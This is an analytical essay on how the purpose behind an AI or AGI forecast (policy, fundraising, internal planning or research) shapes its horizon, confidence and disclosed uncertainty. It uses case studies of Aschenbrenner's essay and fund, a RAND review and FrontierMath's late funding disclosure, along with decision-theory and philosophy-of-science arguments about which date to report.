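# How the Intended Use of an AI Forecast Changes Its Framing and Reliability

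## AI forecasts and the four uses they are made for

An AI forecast is a statement about what artificial intelligence will be able to do, or what effect it will have, by a given date. Company executives, academics, government analysts and amateur forecasters publish them. The best-known ones concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), most commonly defined as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Others concern narrower questions, such as what score a system will reach on an exam or what year software will do a research assistant's job.

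Most AI forecasts are made to get a policy adopted, raise money, plan an organisation's own work, or add to published research. If the purpose shifts a forecast in a predictable direction, a reader who knows the purpose can correct for it. Much of the evidence on whether purpose has this effect comes from fields with longer records than AI's, such as weather forecasting and accounting.

### What a forecast contains

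An invented forecast might read, "There is a 60 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will run the payroll of a 500-person company for a year without human correction, provided that no law forbids it." It contains an event (a year of uncorrected payroll), a date (the end of 2028), a probability (60 percent) and a condition (no law forbids it). The date makes it possible for the forecast to turn out wrong, and the probability lets readers tell a firm belief from a hunch. An honest author uses conditions to state what the forecast depends on, but an author who lists enough of them can explain away any miss.

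A forecast in this strict sense states what its author believes will happen, while a *projection* works out what would follow if stated assumptions held, which its author need not expect. American accountants work under rules that enforce this distinction, but nobody enforces anything similar for predicted AGI dates. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of listed companies, and its *AT Section 301* covers accountants who report on a company's forward-looking financial statements. Under it, a financial forecast presents the results that management expects, while a projection answers a question of the form "What would happen if...?" People who buy shares in a public offering cannot question management about its assumptions, so the PCAOB allows a projection in the offering document only as a supplement to a forecast. A bank negotiating a loan can ask questions,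 so it may receive either. An accountant who reports on a projection must also state its purpose and restrict its use to named parties.

A *scenario* is one described course of events, which may or may not be the one its author thinks likeliest. *AI 2027*, a 2025 narrative of very rapid AI progress, is the best-known example in this field. Climate scientists have argued over the word for longer. The IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary from the UN's climate panel, describes a scenario as a coherent and plausible picture of a possible future, and adds that it is not a forecast. By the same glossary, a projection becomes a forecast when someone calls it "most likely". But the IPCC (2007) observed in its Fourth Assessment Report that definitions of "scenario" vary with the purpose of the exercise, and that some studies use the word for their best guess. Readers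 therefore can't rely on the label and have to look for a claim about likelihood.

*Targets* are dates or levels that an organisation intends to reach. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a livestream, "Our goal is by March 2028 to have a true automated AI researcher" (TechRadar, *OpenAI roadmap revealed*). The company conceded that it might fail completely at this goal. Bellan (2025) reported it under the headline *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, so anyone who read only the headline saw a forecast instead of a goal. An organisation can sensibly set a target that it expects to miss, because a tight date makes people hurry, and this is a good reason not to read a target as a prediction.

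A sincere forecaster with one settled belief can still give several different dates. Suppose she gives an event a 10 percent chance of happening in 2027, 25 percent in 2028, and 10 percent in each of the next three years, and spreads the remaining 35 percent thinly over later decades and "never". Her *mode*, the most likely year, is 2028. Her *median*, the date the event is equally likely to fall before or after, is in the middle of 2030. A *quantile* is the date by which the event has a stated chance of having happened, so her 10 percent quantile is the end of 2027. She can tell one audience "2028", another "2030" and a third "possibly as early as 2027" without misreporting her belief.

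*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70 percent chance, about seventy of them should happen. A single outcome can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because it isn't very surprising when an event with a 30 percent chance happens.

### The four uses

People who want a rule, a budget or a subsidy write forecasts for officials and legislators. In March 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, answered a US government request for advice on a national AI plan with a submission that included a date for "powerful AI". The company uses that term for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can do digital work on their own. A wrong date can hurt the forecasters' credibility somewhat, but the policy decision usually comes long before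 the date does. Agency staff, rival lobbyists and journalists may check the forecast, but none of them has to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, which a company is not when it tells a government when its own products will mature.

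Fundraising forecasts face stricter review. Before a company first sells shares to the public in the United States, it must file a prospectus, called an S-1, with the securities regulator. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft in June 2026 and said it could go public only after the regulator had completed its review. The full text appeared in October. It is an AI forecast as well as a financial document because the core business plan, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI.

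A higher share price brings the company more capital. An error can be expensive, because investors who lose money can sue over a misleading statement, so lawyers have a reason to disclose every danger they can think of. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's filing runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the section includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The regulator is meant to ensure that the company discloses what investors need to know, but it does not vouch for the company's view of the future. When a start-up pitches to a private fund, no official reviews its claims, and the only check is the fund's own questions.

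With internal planning, the organisation that makes the forecast also uses it and bears the consequences if it is wrong. If a laboratory expects a capability too early, it has bought chips and hired staff that it can't yet use. If it expects the capability too late, a competitor develops it first or the safety work isn't ready. Of the four uses, this one gives forecasters the strongest incentive to be accurate, but outsiders rarely see the resulting forecasts. OpenAI's research goals are a partial exception. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had reached the first of them, an "automated research intern", its term for a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including some work that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI set the goal, defined it and took the measurements. It also counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its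 research organisation, a figure that Fortune (2026) repeated from OpenAI's account. Sarma and colleagues point out that the laboratories own the most informative data on AI's part in AI research, such as internal productivity figures, so outsiders can seldom do more than repeat what a laboratory reports.

Researchers write forecasts mainly for other researchers. The standard example is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2025. Researchers stand to gain publication and reputation from a forecast. They lose little if it is wrong, and only much later, since many of these forecasts concern dates decades away. Peer reviewers can check the method before publication but not the prediction, and even the methods behind some of the most important models have received little checking. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic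 attempt by independent researchers to reproduce the influential models of AGI timing. Yet these models shape expectations in industry and government, so a forecast written as research can end up serving as a policy document.

Real documents mix purposes. *Questions to Ask of Any Forecast*, a chapter from the business book *Future Savvy*, offers a coarser division that handles mixtures better. "Future-aligning" forecasts help someone adapt early to a change, and "future-influencing" forecasts are meant to bring a change about or prevent it. Many do both. An internal plan is future-aligning while it stays private. Once the company announces it in a livestream, it may also attract recruits and investors, whatever the reason for the announcement. OpenAI's stated reason is that the public needs to understand what happens inside leading laboratories. The chapter also holds that future-aligning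 forecasts will on balance be more accurate, because the people who make them aim for accuracy. This argument rests on motive, and only a record of outcomes could confirm it.

### Two senses of "reliable"

Calling a forecast reliable can mean that it will match what happens or that it is safe to act on, and one can be true without the other. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) called the match with events *quality* and the benefit to people making decisions *value*. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote his statement that "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value" and acquire it by influencing what users decide.

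The Australian weather research centre CAWCR gives two examples in which a forecast's quality differs from its value. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but almost no value, because everyone already expects them. At an airport, a missed fog does far more harm than a false alarm, so forecasters may be right to warn of fog more often than it occurs. Those warnings will serve the airport well but score badly on standard measures of accuracy. A *loss function* assigns a penalty to each possible error, and a pilot's differs from a picnicker's. Users of AI forecasts also have different loss functions. A ministry that needs five years to build a testing agency may do well to act on a date that will probably prove too early, while an investor who buys shares based on that date may lose everything.

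Murphy's third kind of goodness is *consistency*, which is whether the forecast matches what the forecaster privately thinks. It is the hardest of the three for an outsider to judge. Brooks and Doswell (1996), who compared weather forecasts with observations, wrote that they could not say anything about it. Yet consistency separates two faults that look identical in a published forecast. An entrepreneur who sincerely believes in an impossible date has *optimism bias*, the tendency to overestimate how well or how soon things will go. One who knows the date is impossible and publishes it anyway, to win approval or money, commits *strategic misrepresentation*.

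### Why AGI forecasts are hard to check

Weather forecasters learn about their errors every day. CAWCR illustrates this with an invented year of daily rain forecasts. The forecaster predicted rain on 120 days, and it rained on 82 of them. It also rained on 23 days that were forecast to be dry. The forecasts were right on 304 of 365 days, or 83 percent. The ratio of rain forecasts to rainy days is more useful. It was 120 to 105, or 1.14, so the forecaster predicted rain too often, and a user can adjust for that. Having a similar ratio for each purpose AI forecasts serve would help a lot in deciding how to read them.

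Nobody can score AGI forecasts for accuracy. Sarma and colleagues found none that had resolved, because AGI is a one-time event and they judged that it had not happened as of early 2026. Success on other questions is a weak substitute. A forecaster may be well calibrated on whether an AI system will score above 90 percent on a named exam by a named year, but badly calibrated on when systems will reach human-level intelligence.

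People also disagree about what counts as AGI. Some definitions require a system to do most economically valuable work, others require it to match the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task, and others concern economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Wording alone can change a forecast substantially. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median dates for "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labor" were 69 years apart. Specialists also use these terms inconsistently. The RAND review defines high-level machine intelligence in one place as outperforming humans at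 every task, and in another as doing most professions about as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar. In remarks quoted by TechRadar, Altman called the term AGI "hugely overloaded" and instead offered a dated goal with its own definition.

Forecasts can also change the outcome they predict. Optimistic ones attract money and talent, which may speed up AI development, and alarming ones may bring regulation that slows it down. Sarma and colleagues draw a comparison with Moore's Law, an observation about the pace of progress in computer chips that the industry adopted as its schedule. Gordon Moore described it as more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. When a forecast attracts billions in investment and then comes true, it is hard to tell how much the forecast itself contributed to the outcome.

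### Where a purpose can show

The forecasts can be compared even without the outcomes, and a forecast's purpose can affect four of its features. The first is the *horizon*, the time between the making of the forecast and the date it gives for the event. The second is confidence, which is the probability the author states or, where there is no number, the choice between "will" and "could". The third is scenario choice, the decision about which of many possible futures to describe in full. Readers tend to remember that future whatever odds the author gave it. The fourth is disclosed uncertainty, which covers the ranges, conditions and caveats that the author prints next to the headline date. An author can disclose too much as well as too little, because a reader may not find the one warning that matters among 69,800 words.

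## Finding out what a forecast was made for

Authors seldom state the purpose of a forecast, so readers have to infer it, and a document written for one purpose is often used for another after publication. Six questions help. Their order matters a little, because readers can usually answer the first two from the text itself, while the rest take some searching.

1. Who is the audience? Officials control laws and budgets, investors control money, and fellow researchers control neither. A writer who explains what a graphics chip is but not what a security clearance is probably has officials in mind.
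2. What does the author want that audience to do? It may be to pass a law, buy shares or apply for a job. If there is no request, research is the likeliest purpose, though some authors publish a forecast first and make the request later.
3. Who paid for it? This includes whoever paid for the data behind the forecast, and whoever the author hopes will pay next.
4. What does the author lose if the forecast is wrong? Any loss usually comes long after the gains from being believed.
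5. Who reviewed it? Reviewers count for more if they disagree with the author and had the power to stop publication.
6. Can anyone sue over it? The threat of a suit can make one person's belief look weaker in an offering document than in an interview.

The answers reveal which way an author is under pressure to lean. They don't reveal whether the author leaned.

### How a purpose changes what readers see

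The purpose of a forecast can affect who makes it, what they report, and whether others publish and repeat it. Purpose can therefore shift the published dates even when every forecaster reports what they believe. Most people who suspect a forecast, though, suspect misreporting, such as a forecaster writing 2030 when they believe 2035.

Suppose ten analysts have median dates for AGI that run from 2029 to 2047 at two-year intervals and average 2038. A fund that invests in AI hires the three with the earliest dates, because they are the ones who find its strategy convincing. The average date in the fund's publications is then 2031, seven years earlier than the average for all ten. All three analysts write exactly what they think, so their forecasts have what Murphy called consistency, and checking their sincerity would not reveal the bias introduced by the fund's hiring.

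Rules that protect forecasters' independence can also select for people with particular beliefs. In 2025 three researchers left Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate jobs. Some people who worry about AI catastrophe wanted forecasting institutes to stop their staff from profiting from the AI boom. Others objected that an institute could do this only by hiring people who already believed that AGI was near and dangerous, which would bias its forecasts towards that belief.

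Repetition affects which existing forecasts the public sees. In a *Fortune* profile, Sharon Goldman (2025) observes that many long essays about AI risk and strategy appear every year and that most disappear after a short debate on niche forums. If early dates spread better than late ones, the public will see mostly early dates even when forecasters as a group have no bias. Researchers have tried to measure the size of this effect.

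The right correction depends on the cause. A reader who suspects misreporting can adjust the forecaster's date. If the problem is selection, it helps to look for the analysts the fund didn't hire. If it is repetition, it helps to look for forecasts that nobody quoted, for example in the full set of answers to a survey.

### An essay and a fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* online on June 4, 2024. In it, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" (Aschenbrenner, 2024). He extended two trends, growth in the computing power used to train leading models and improvement in algorithms. Each contributed about a threefold gain a year (half an order of magnitude), for a combined tenfold gain. He added the gains from turning chatbots into agents that can carry out long tasks. Similar gains had taken models from roughly a preschooler's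 ability to a smart high-schooler's in four years, and he expected another jump of that size by 2027. Automated AI researchers would then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, producing superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people.

The essay is clearly a policy argument about American national security. Aschenbrenner wants the AI laboratories locked down against Chinese spies and the United States kept ahead of China. He also predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, which is close to what he recommends. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with him at OpenAI, told Goldman that he expected "some general or national security person" to read the essay and decide that it required action. Two months later, Kannegieter (2024) also treated the essay as a national security argument in *AI Timelines and National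 Security*, and argued that its claims about imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

Aschenbrenner announced his fund and his essay together, though people often describe the fund as coming after the essay. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview released on the same day as the essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced him as someone launching an investment firm. The firm, also called Situational Awareness, gives September 2024 as its founding date. Its first backers were Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross and the brothers Patrick and John Collison, all well-known technology investors. OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information, an account he disputes. Some former colleagues told Goldman they suspected he had prepared the launch while still at OpenAI.

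Someone who read only the essay could easily have missed this, because its introduction mentions Aschenbrenner's past job at OpenAI but not his investment firm. His personal website disclosed the firm, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) billed him as the fund's founder when it used the essay as the paper for a seminar that September. By then the essay was serving as a policy argument, an investment thesis and academic reading. Aschenbrenner had announced it on his blog in market terms, writing that "virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI."

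He told Patel, "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x." An event is "priced in" when share prices already reflect it. The fund therefore profits when other investors come to share his forecast, and a persuasive essay directly helps convince them. They could come to share it years before AGI arrives, or even if it never does.

Aschenbrenner's friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, sees the fund as a sign of sincerity because Aschenbrenner was backing his claims with his own money. A spokesperson said in 2025 that almost all of his net worth was in it. Being wrong would cost him real money, but Aschenbrenner himself described the limits of that risk. He repeated to Patel a friend's joke that the firm was a perfect hedge for him: if AGI came this decade, his intelligence would lose its market value but he would own capital, and if it didn't, the firm would do badly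 but he would still be a clever man in his twenties.

Aschenbrenner published the essay himself after feedback from friends, and nobody outside his circle had to approve it. The readers he thanks were well informed but not independent. Those he thanks for discussions include Patel, Douglas and Carl Shulman, who became the fund's director of research. He also thanks Avital Balwit, who, according to *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026), is now his wife and chief of staff to the head of Anthropic, a company in which the fund has a large stake.

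Legal exposure seems to have made the forecast on the fund's website more cautious. In the interview, Aschenbrenner said the firm would bet on AGI and superintelligence "before the decade is out". The website, which carries a notice that it is not offering securities, gives no date for AGI. There, the fund states only its belief that AI will be the main driver of global market returns over the next decade.

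The fund did extremely well and then nearly collapsed. Fortune (2026) repeated a report that it had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. When AI shares fell in July 2026, its banks demanded more collateral, and it had to sell its listed shares to Citadel, a larger investment firm. Its assets dropped to about $10 billion, from a peak of $45 billion according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* gives a third-quarter loss of 65 percent after fees but a gain of 88.5 percent for the year to September. Both can be right because the fund had reportedly gained 439 percent in the first half. An investor who put in $100 in January would have had $539 at the end of June and about $189 at the end of September, while one who put in $100 at the end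 of June would have had $35 by then. These amounts don't include losses from the October fall in AI shares.

None of these returns tests the forecast of AGI by 2027. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* makes this point about the loss, and it also applies to the gains. Shares in memory-chip makers can rise sharply because companies are building data centres, even if those data centres never produce AGI.

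Aschenbrenner's fund managed more than $10 billion as of November 2026, and Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reports that he was considering borrowing again and seeking new outside capital in 2027. On November 24 he sent investors a 167-page letter. Dina (2026) quotes its boldest claim in the headline *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. The letter also contains forecasts of particular interest to investors, which 晓静 (2026) summarises in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*. Aschenbrenner predicts that by the end of 2027 the leading laboratories will together have annualised revenue of more than $1 trillion, and that more than 400 companies in the S&P 500 may have only "limited value".

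He doesn't seem to have moved his date forward in the letter to attract money, because the essay already implied superintelligence by about 2028. It put AGI in 2027 and allowed a year or less for the next step. The purpose shows more clearly in the choice of events, since the essay emphasizes spies and a government project, while the letter emphasizes revenues and doomed companies. The matching dates don't rule out bias, though, because he had the fund in mind when he wrote both. A dated forecast from before he planned the fund would be better evidence. One former OpenAI employee remembers him giving a talk to the whole company that previewed the essay's themes, which suggests that he held the views before he had a fund to sell, though not that he had the same dates in mind.

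*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later scoring of the essay, finds its dated predictions more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. This difference is only weak evidence of wishful thinking. The political predictions were the ones closest to his policy aims, but the same analysis gives a simpler explanation, which is that political decisions follow less predictable processes.

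### A forecaster with less at stake

The purpose of the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues is much easier to identify, because its opening pages answer most of the six questions. Three of its eight recommendations are mainly for US policymakers, whom it advises to prepare for a range of futures instead of one date. The other five are for a wider group that includes research funders, academics, AI laboratories and forecasting platforms. RAND's researchers started the project themselves and paid for it with operating income and philanthropic gifts. RAND states that its clients and donors have no influence over findings, and refers readers to a web page with the full list of donors. The people thanked for feedback include Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, a forecast whose own purpose is in dispute, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects AI to change the economy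 slowly. A separate quality assurance team also took part. The review endorses no forecast, so it has no headline date that could be skewed to suit its purpose.

The funding statement's promise about donors doesn't address two other interests, though neither is evidence of distortion. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments and philanthropists pay for more independent testing of AI systems, and they name RAND among the organisations that already do some of it, so RAND could benefit from its own recommendation. They also disclose that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting, while human researchers directed, checked and revised it. Those companies have a commercial interest in the subject.

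RAND's independence also gives it less reason than an investor to get the date right, because its finances will hardly change whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2060. Sarma and colleagues themselves count capital investment as a useful signal because investors have "skin in the game". But investments are evidence of what investors believe will be profitable, which is a narrower question than when AGI will arrive, and a fund manager's public statements are even less informative.

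### An interest disclosed late

The published record of who paid for an AI test can be incomplete at first. Forecasters extend the trend in test scores to estimate future abilities, so a flawed score can end up in forecasts by people with no connection to the test's sponsor. In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI systems. OpenAI had paid for the problems, but Epoch didn't mention this in the paper that introduced them. Epoch added an acknowledgement in a revision on December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems, compared with less than 2 percent for earlier models.

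Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role either. After complaints in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He admitted that Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, except for a set that Epoch was holding back for its own tests, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on them.

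When Epoch tested the public version of o3 that April, it scored about 10 percent. OpenAI had announced results for a different version that used more computing power, so the lower score doesn't show that the company cheated. Still, a forecaster who had put the December figure on a trend line was relying on a test result from the company with the most to gain from it. The paper named no sponsor for its first six weeks. A missing funding statement is therefore weak evidence that no interested party paid, and it is worth checking later versions of a paper before using its numbers.

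### Do incentives favour early dates?

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, argued that forecasts across the whole field lean towards early dates. In her essay, *The AI Timelines Scam*, she reasoned that funders value a project that might succeed soon more than one that might succeed in fifty years, so people who need funding are under pressure to predict success soon. Her example is Henry Markram, who said in 2009 that a simulation of the human brain was possible within ten years. His Human Brain Project later won European backing with a planned budget of about a billion euros, but produced no such simulation.

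Fear of a rival adds to the pressure. In the 1980s, advocates of AI research outside Japan argued for spending at home by pointing to Fifth Generation, an ambitious AI programme funded by Japan's government, which fell far short of its aims. Taylor also objected to an organisation that expected AGI within twenty years but kept many of its reasons secret, on the grounds that publishing them would speed AGI up. Outsiders couldn't check such a claim. She thought motivated reasoning was common but, despite the word "scam", didn't think most people were consciously lying. She allowed that AGI might still come within twenty years.

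Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog *Slate Star Codex*, replied that she had listed the pressures on only one side. Someone could describe all the biases that lead people to support one political party, he wrote, without showing that its supporters are more biased than the other party's. There are also pressures towards late dates. A company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to say that dangerous AI is far off, and an academic may fear looking foolish for predicting it soon. Aschenbrenner told Patel that AGI had been "kind of a dirty word" even at OpenAI, and that most people who see it coming work in laboratories or other positions where they can't speak freely. He has an interest in presenting himself as one of the few who can speak freely, but if he is right, some of the earliest forecasts never become public.

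Alexander also argued that an observation supports a belief only if it is more likely when the belief is true than when it is false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that predicted AGI dates lean early, and then reads a persuasive essay about the incentives to predict early. If a skilled writer could produce that essay 90 percent of the time whether or not the dates lean early, the reader should stay at 30 percent. Taylor answered that she couldn't have written an equally persuasive essay about pressures towards late dates without lying. If she is right, the essay is some evidence that the dates lean early. For example, if a writer could produce it 90 percent of the time when the dates lean early but only 30 percent of the time when they don't, the reader's estimate should rise to about 56 percent. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Alexander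 suggested starting with a survey of AI researchers on what they would feel uncomfortable saying.

A forecast can be true even if its author is proven to be biased. A motive is a reason to give less weight to the author's word, but it has no bearing on the parts of an argument that readers can check. Aschenbrenner states that his essay draws on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip", meaning talk among people in San Francisco. Anyone can test his figures for the growth of computing power against public data, and his fund makes no difference to the result. The fund matters a great deal for the gossip, because readers have only his judgement to rely on. Motive also matters for the organisation that Taylor criticised, because readers can't check a forecaster's reasons if they are kept secret.

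## When a different use justifies a different date

Two people with identical beliefs about AGI can give dates more than twenty years apart without either being dishonest or mistaken. Suppose an official and a lender consult the same forecast. The official has to decide when a new agency for testing AI systems must be ready, and she writes 2029 in her plan. The lender has to decide how long a start-up that will earn nothing before AGI might need credit, and he writes 2052 in his.

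Their forecast of the wait from the end of 2026 is a *lognormal* distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The median is 8 years and the spread (sigma) is 0.9, which gives about a two-in-three chance of a wait between 3.3 and 19.7 years. The numbers are illustrative, but the shape is common in AGI forecasts, which tend to rise to an early peak and then decline over decades. With this shape, the usual ways of reducing a forecast to one date give very different answers.

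| Summary | Date | Chance that AGI has arrived by then | A question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent quantile | mid-2029 | 10% | When should we be ready, if being late is very costly? |
| Mode | mid-2030 | 18% | Which single date is likeliest? |
| Median | end of 2034 | 50% | When do the odds become even? |
| Mean | end of 2038 | 67% | How many years of running costs should we expect to pay? |
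| 90 percent quantile | spring 2052 | 90% | How long might the money have to last? |

### The planner's rule

The official can make two kinds of error. If AGI arrives before the agency is ready, each year of lateness costs $a$. If the agency is ready before AGI arrives, each idle year costs $b$. Write $f(t)$ for the probability density of AGI arriving at time $t$, and $F(d)$ for the probability that it arrives by date $d$. The expected cost of being ready at $d$ is then

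$$C(d) = a\int_0^d (d-t)f(t)\,dt + b\int_d^\infty (t-d)f(t)\,dt.$$

Now suppose she postpones the agency slightly. With probability $F(d)$, AGI is already here and the delay adds to her costs at the rate $a$. With probability $1-F(d)$, it isn't, and the delay saves money at the rate $b$. She should keep postponing until the expected loss equals the expected saving:

$$aF(d) = b\,(1-F(d)), \quad\text{so}\quad F(d) = \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

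If a late year costs nine times as much as an idle one, $a = 9b$ and $F(d) = 1/10$. She should therefore prepare for the 10 percent date, mid-2029, even though there is a 90 percent chance that it will prove too early. With $b$ at $10 million and $a$ at $90 million, that plan has an expected cost of about $102 million. Preparing for the median would cost about $219 million, because AGI would be much more likely to arrive before the agency is finished.

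The rule gives the date by which the agency should be ready, so work has to start earlier. If the agency takes five years to build, it can no longer be ready by mid-2029. The best remaining choice is to start at once and accept a 30 percent chance that AGI arrives before it is ready.

For the lender, by contrast, choosing too early a date is the more expensive mistake. If the start-up's credit ends before AGI arrives, he may lose the whole loan, while unused credit costs him little. If a year of shortfall costs nine times as much as a year of unused credit, the same formula gives the 90 percent date, 2052, and he may reasonably decide not to lend.

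The best date to give depends on the loss function, as Gneiting (2009) explains in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. A forecaster should give the median to minimise the average size of the error, or the mean to minimise the average squared error. If every miss outside a narrow window is equally bad, the best date is the middle of the most likely window, which is close to the mode.

In a simulation from the same paper, three forecasters predict a volatile asset price 100,000 times. The "statistician" knows the process that generates the price and reports the mean, the "optimist" always says 5, and the "pessimist" always says 0.05. The statistician has the lowest squared error. But the pessimist narrowly beats her on average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist beats her when the score is the error as a share of the forecast (0.87 against 0.97). If she learns the scoring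 rule in advance, she can beat both by multiplying her usual answer by 0.455 for absolute error and by 2.366 for the error as a share of the forecast. Those two answers differ by a factor of about five, though they come from the same beliefs about the price.

Forecasters seem to use this freedom systematically. In *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2006) studied economists who had given both a single prediction and a set of probabilities. The economists summarised their probabilities in different ways, and their single predictions tended to be more favourable than the middle of their own distributions. Those who leaned towards good news in one survey tended to do so in later ones. Either an unstated loss function or optimism could explain this, but the single predictions aren't enough to tell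 which. The researchers concluded that such surveys should ask for probabilities instead.

### Which use can claim which date

People who make policy or plan for an organisation can justify using an early date when preparing too late would hurt them more than preparing too early. But this depends on the decision. A laboratory that would go bankrupt if it bought chips two years too soon has a reason to plan for a date after the median, even if its safety team plans for 2029.

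Researchers don't know who will use their work, so they have the best reason to publish the whole distribution. If they must give one date, the median is the natural choice because a year of error counts the same in either direction. The mean is more useful for a budget. Monitoring that costs $1 million a year until AGI arrives has an expected total cost of about $12 million, but multiplying the annual cost by the median wait would give only $8 million. However, the mean depends heavily on the far tail, and it has no finite value if there is any chance that AGI never arrives. The median is still finite in that case, as long as the probability of "never" is below one half.

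The mode suits a writer who has to set a story in a particular year, as *AI 2027* did. It is a poor guide to when AGI will have arrived, because the lognormal forecast gives an 82 percent chance that AGI will come after the mode.

Fundraising is a weaker reason to use an early date than people might expect. Investors who need AGI revenue to get their money back lose if that revenue comes late, so they should ask for a late quantile. An early date can still matter to someone deciding when to buy shares, but that person, like Aschenbrenner's fund, needs a forecast of when other investors will change their minds.

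### Should forecasters weigh the costs themselves?

In the official's case, the forecast came first and the costs second. Philosophers of science have argued for decades over whether anyone can keep the two apart. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, held that scientists can't, and his argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
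2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which Rudner supported with examples. We demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had considered the question in those terms.

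Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected premise 1. In his view, scientists should assign probabilities and let other people decide what to do. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A physician wants to give it to children and a veterinarian wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will give one of them the wrong answer. Using the stricter standard for both doesn't help, because it is too strict for the monkeys. If the scientist reports one probability, the physician and the veterinarian can each weigh it against the consequences of a mistake in their own case, as the official and the lender did with their forecast.

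Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 70 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 70 percent, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He didn't think this settled the problem, and listed Rudner's objection among difficulties that "may be fatal" to his own view.

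In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to choices that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. She discusses a 1978 study in which researchers fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Pathologists' decisions about doubtful slides affect the data before anyone calculates a cancer rate. Counting every doubtful slide as a tumour risks needless regulation, while counting none risks people's health.

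But Douglas also limits the role of values. They can affect how much evidence a scientist should demand, but they can't serve as evidence themselves. This limit is the most useful part of the debate for AI forecasts. Although the harm that early AGI would do to an unprepared country is a good reason to prepare for AGI by 2029, it isn't evidence that AGI will arrive by then.

### When the probabilities are themselves judgements

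Jeffrey's division of labour looks attractive for AGI forecasts because their users differ so much. A forecaster who builds a ministry's costs into the date makes that date less useful to an investor.

The probability is hard to obtain. A forecaster can't observe more arrivals of AGI the way a vaccine tester can open more vials. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas describes a milder version of this problem in epidemiology. Death certificates are unreliable for some rare cancers, and researchers don't know how unreliable, so they can't quantify the resulting uncertainty precisely. Even where they can estimate it, they have to decide whether the estimate is good enough, and that decision again depends on the consequences of error.

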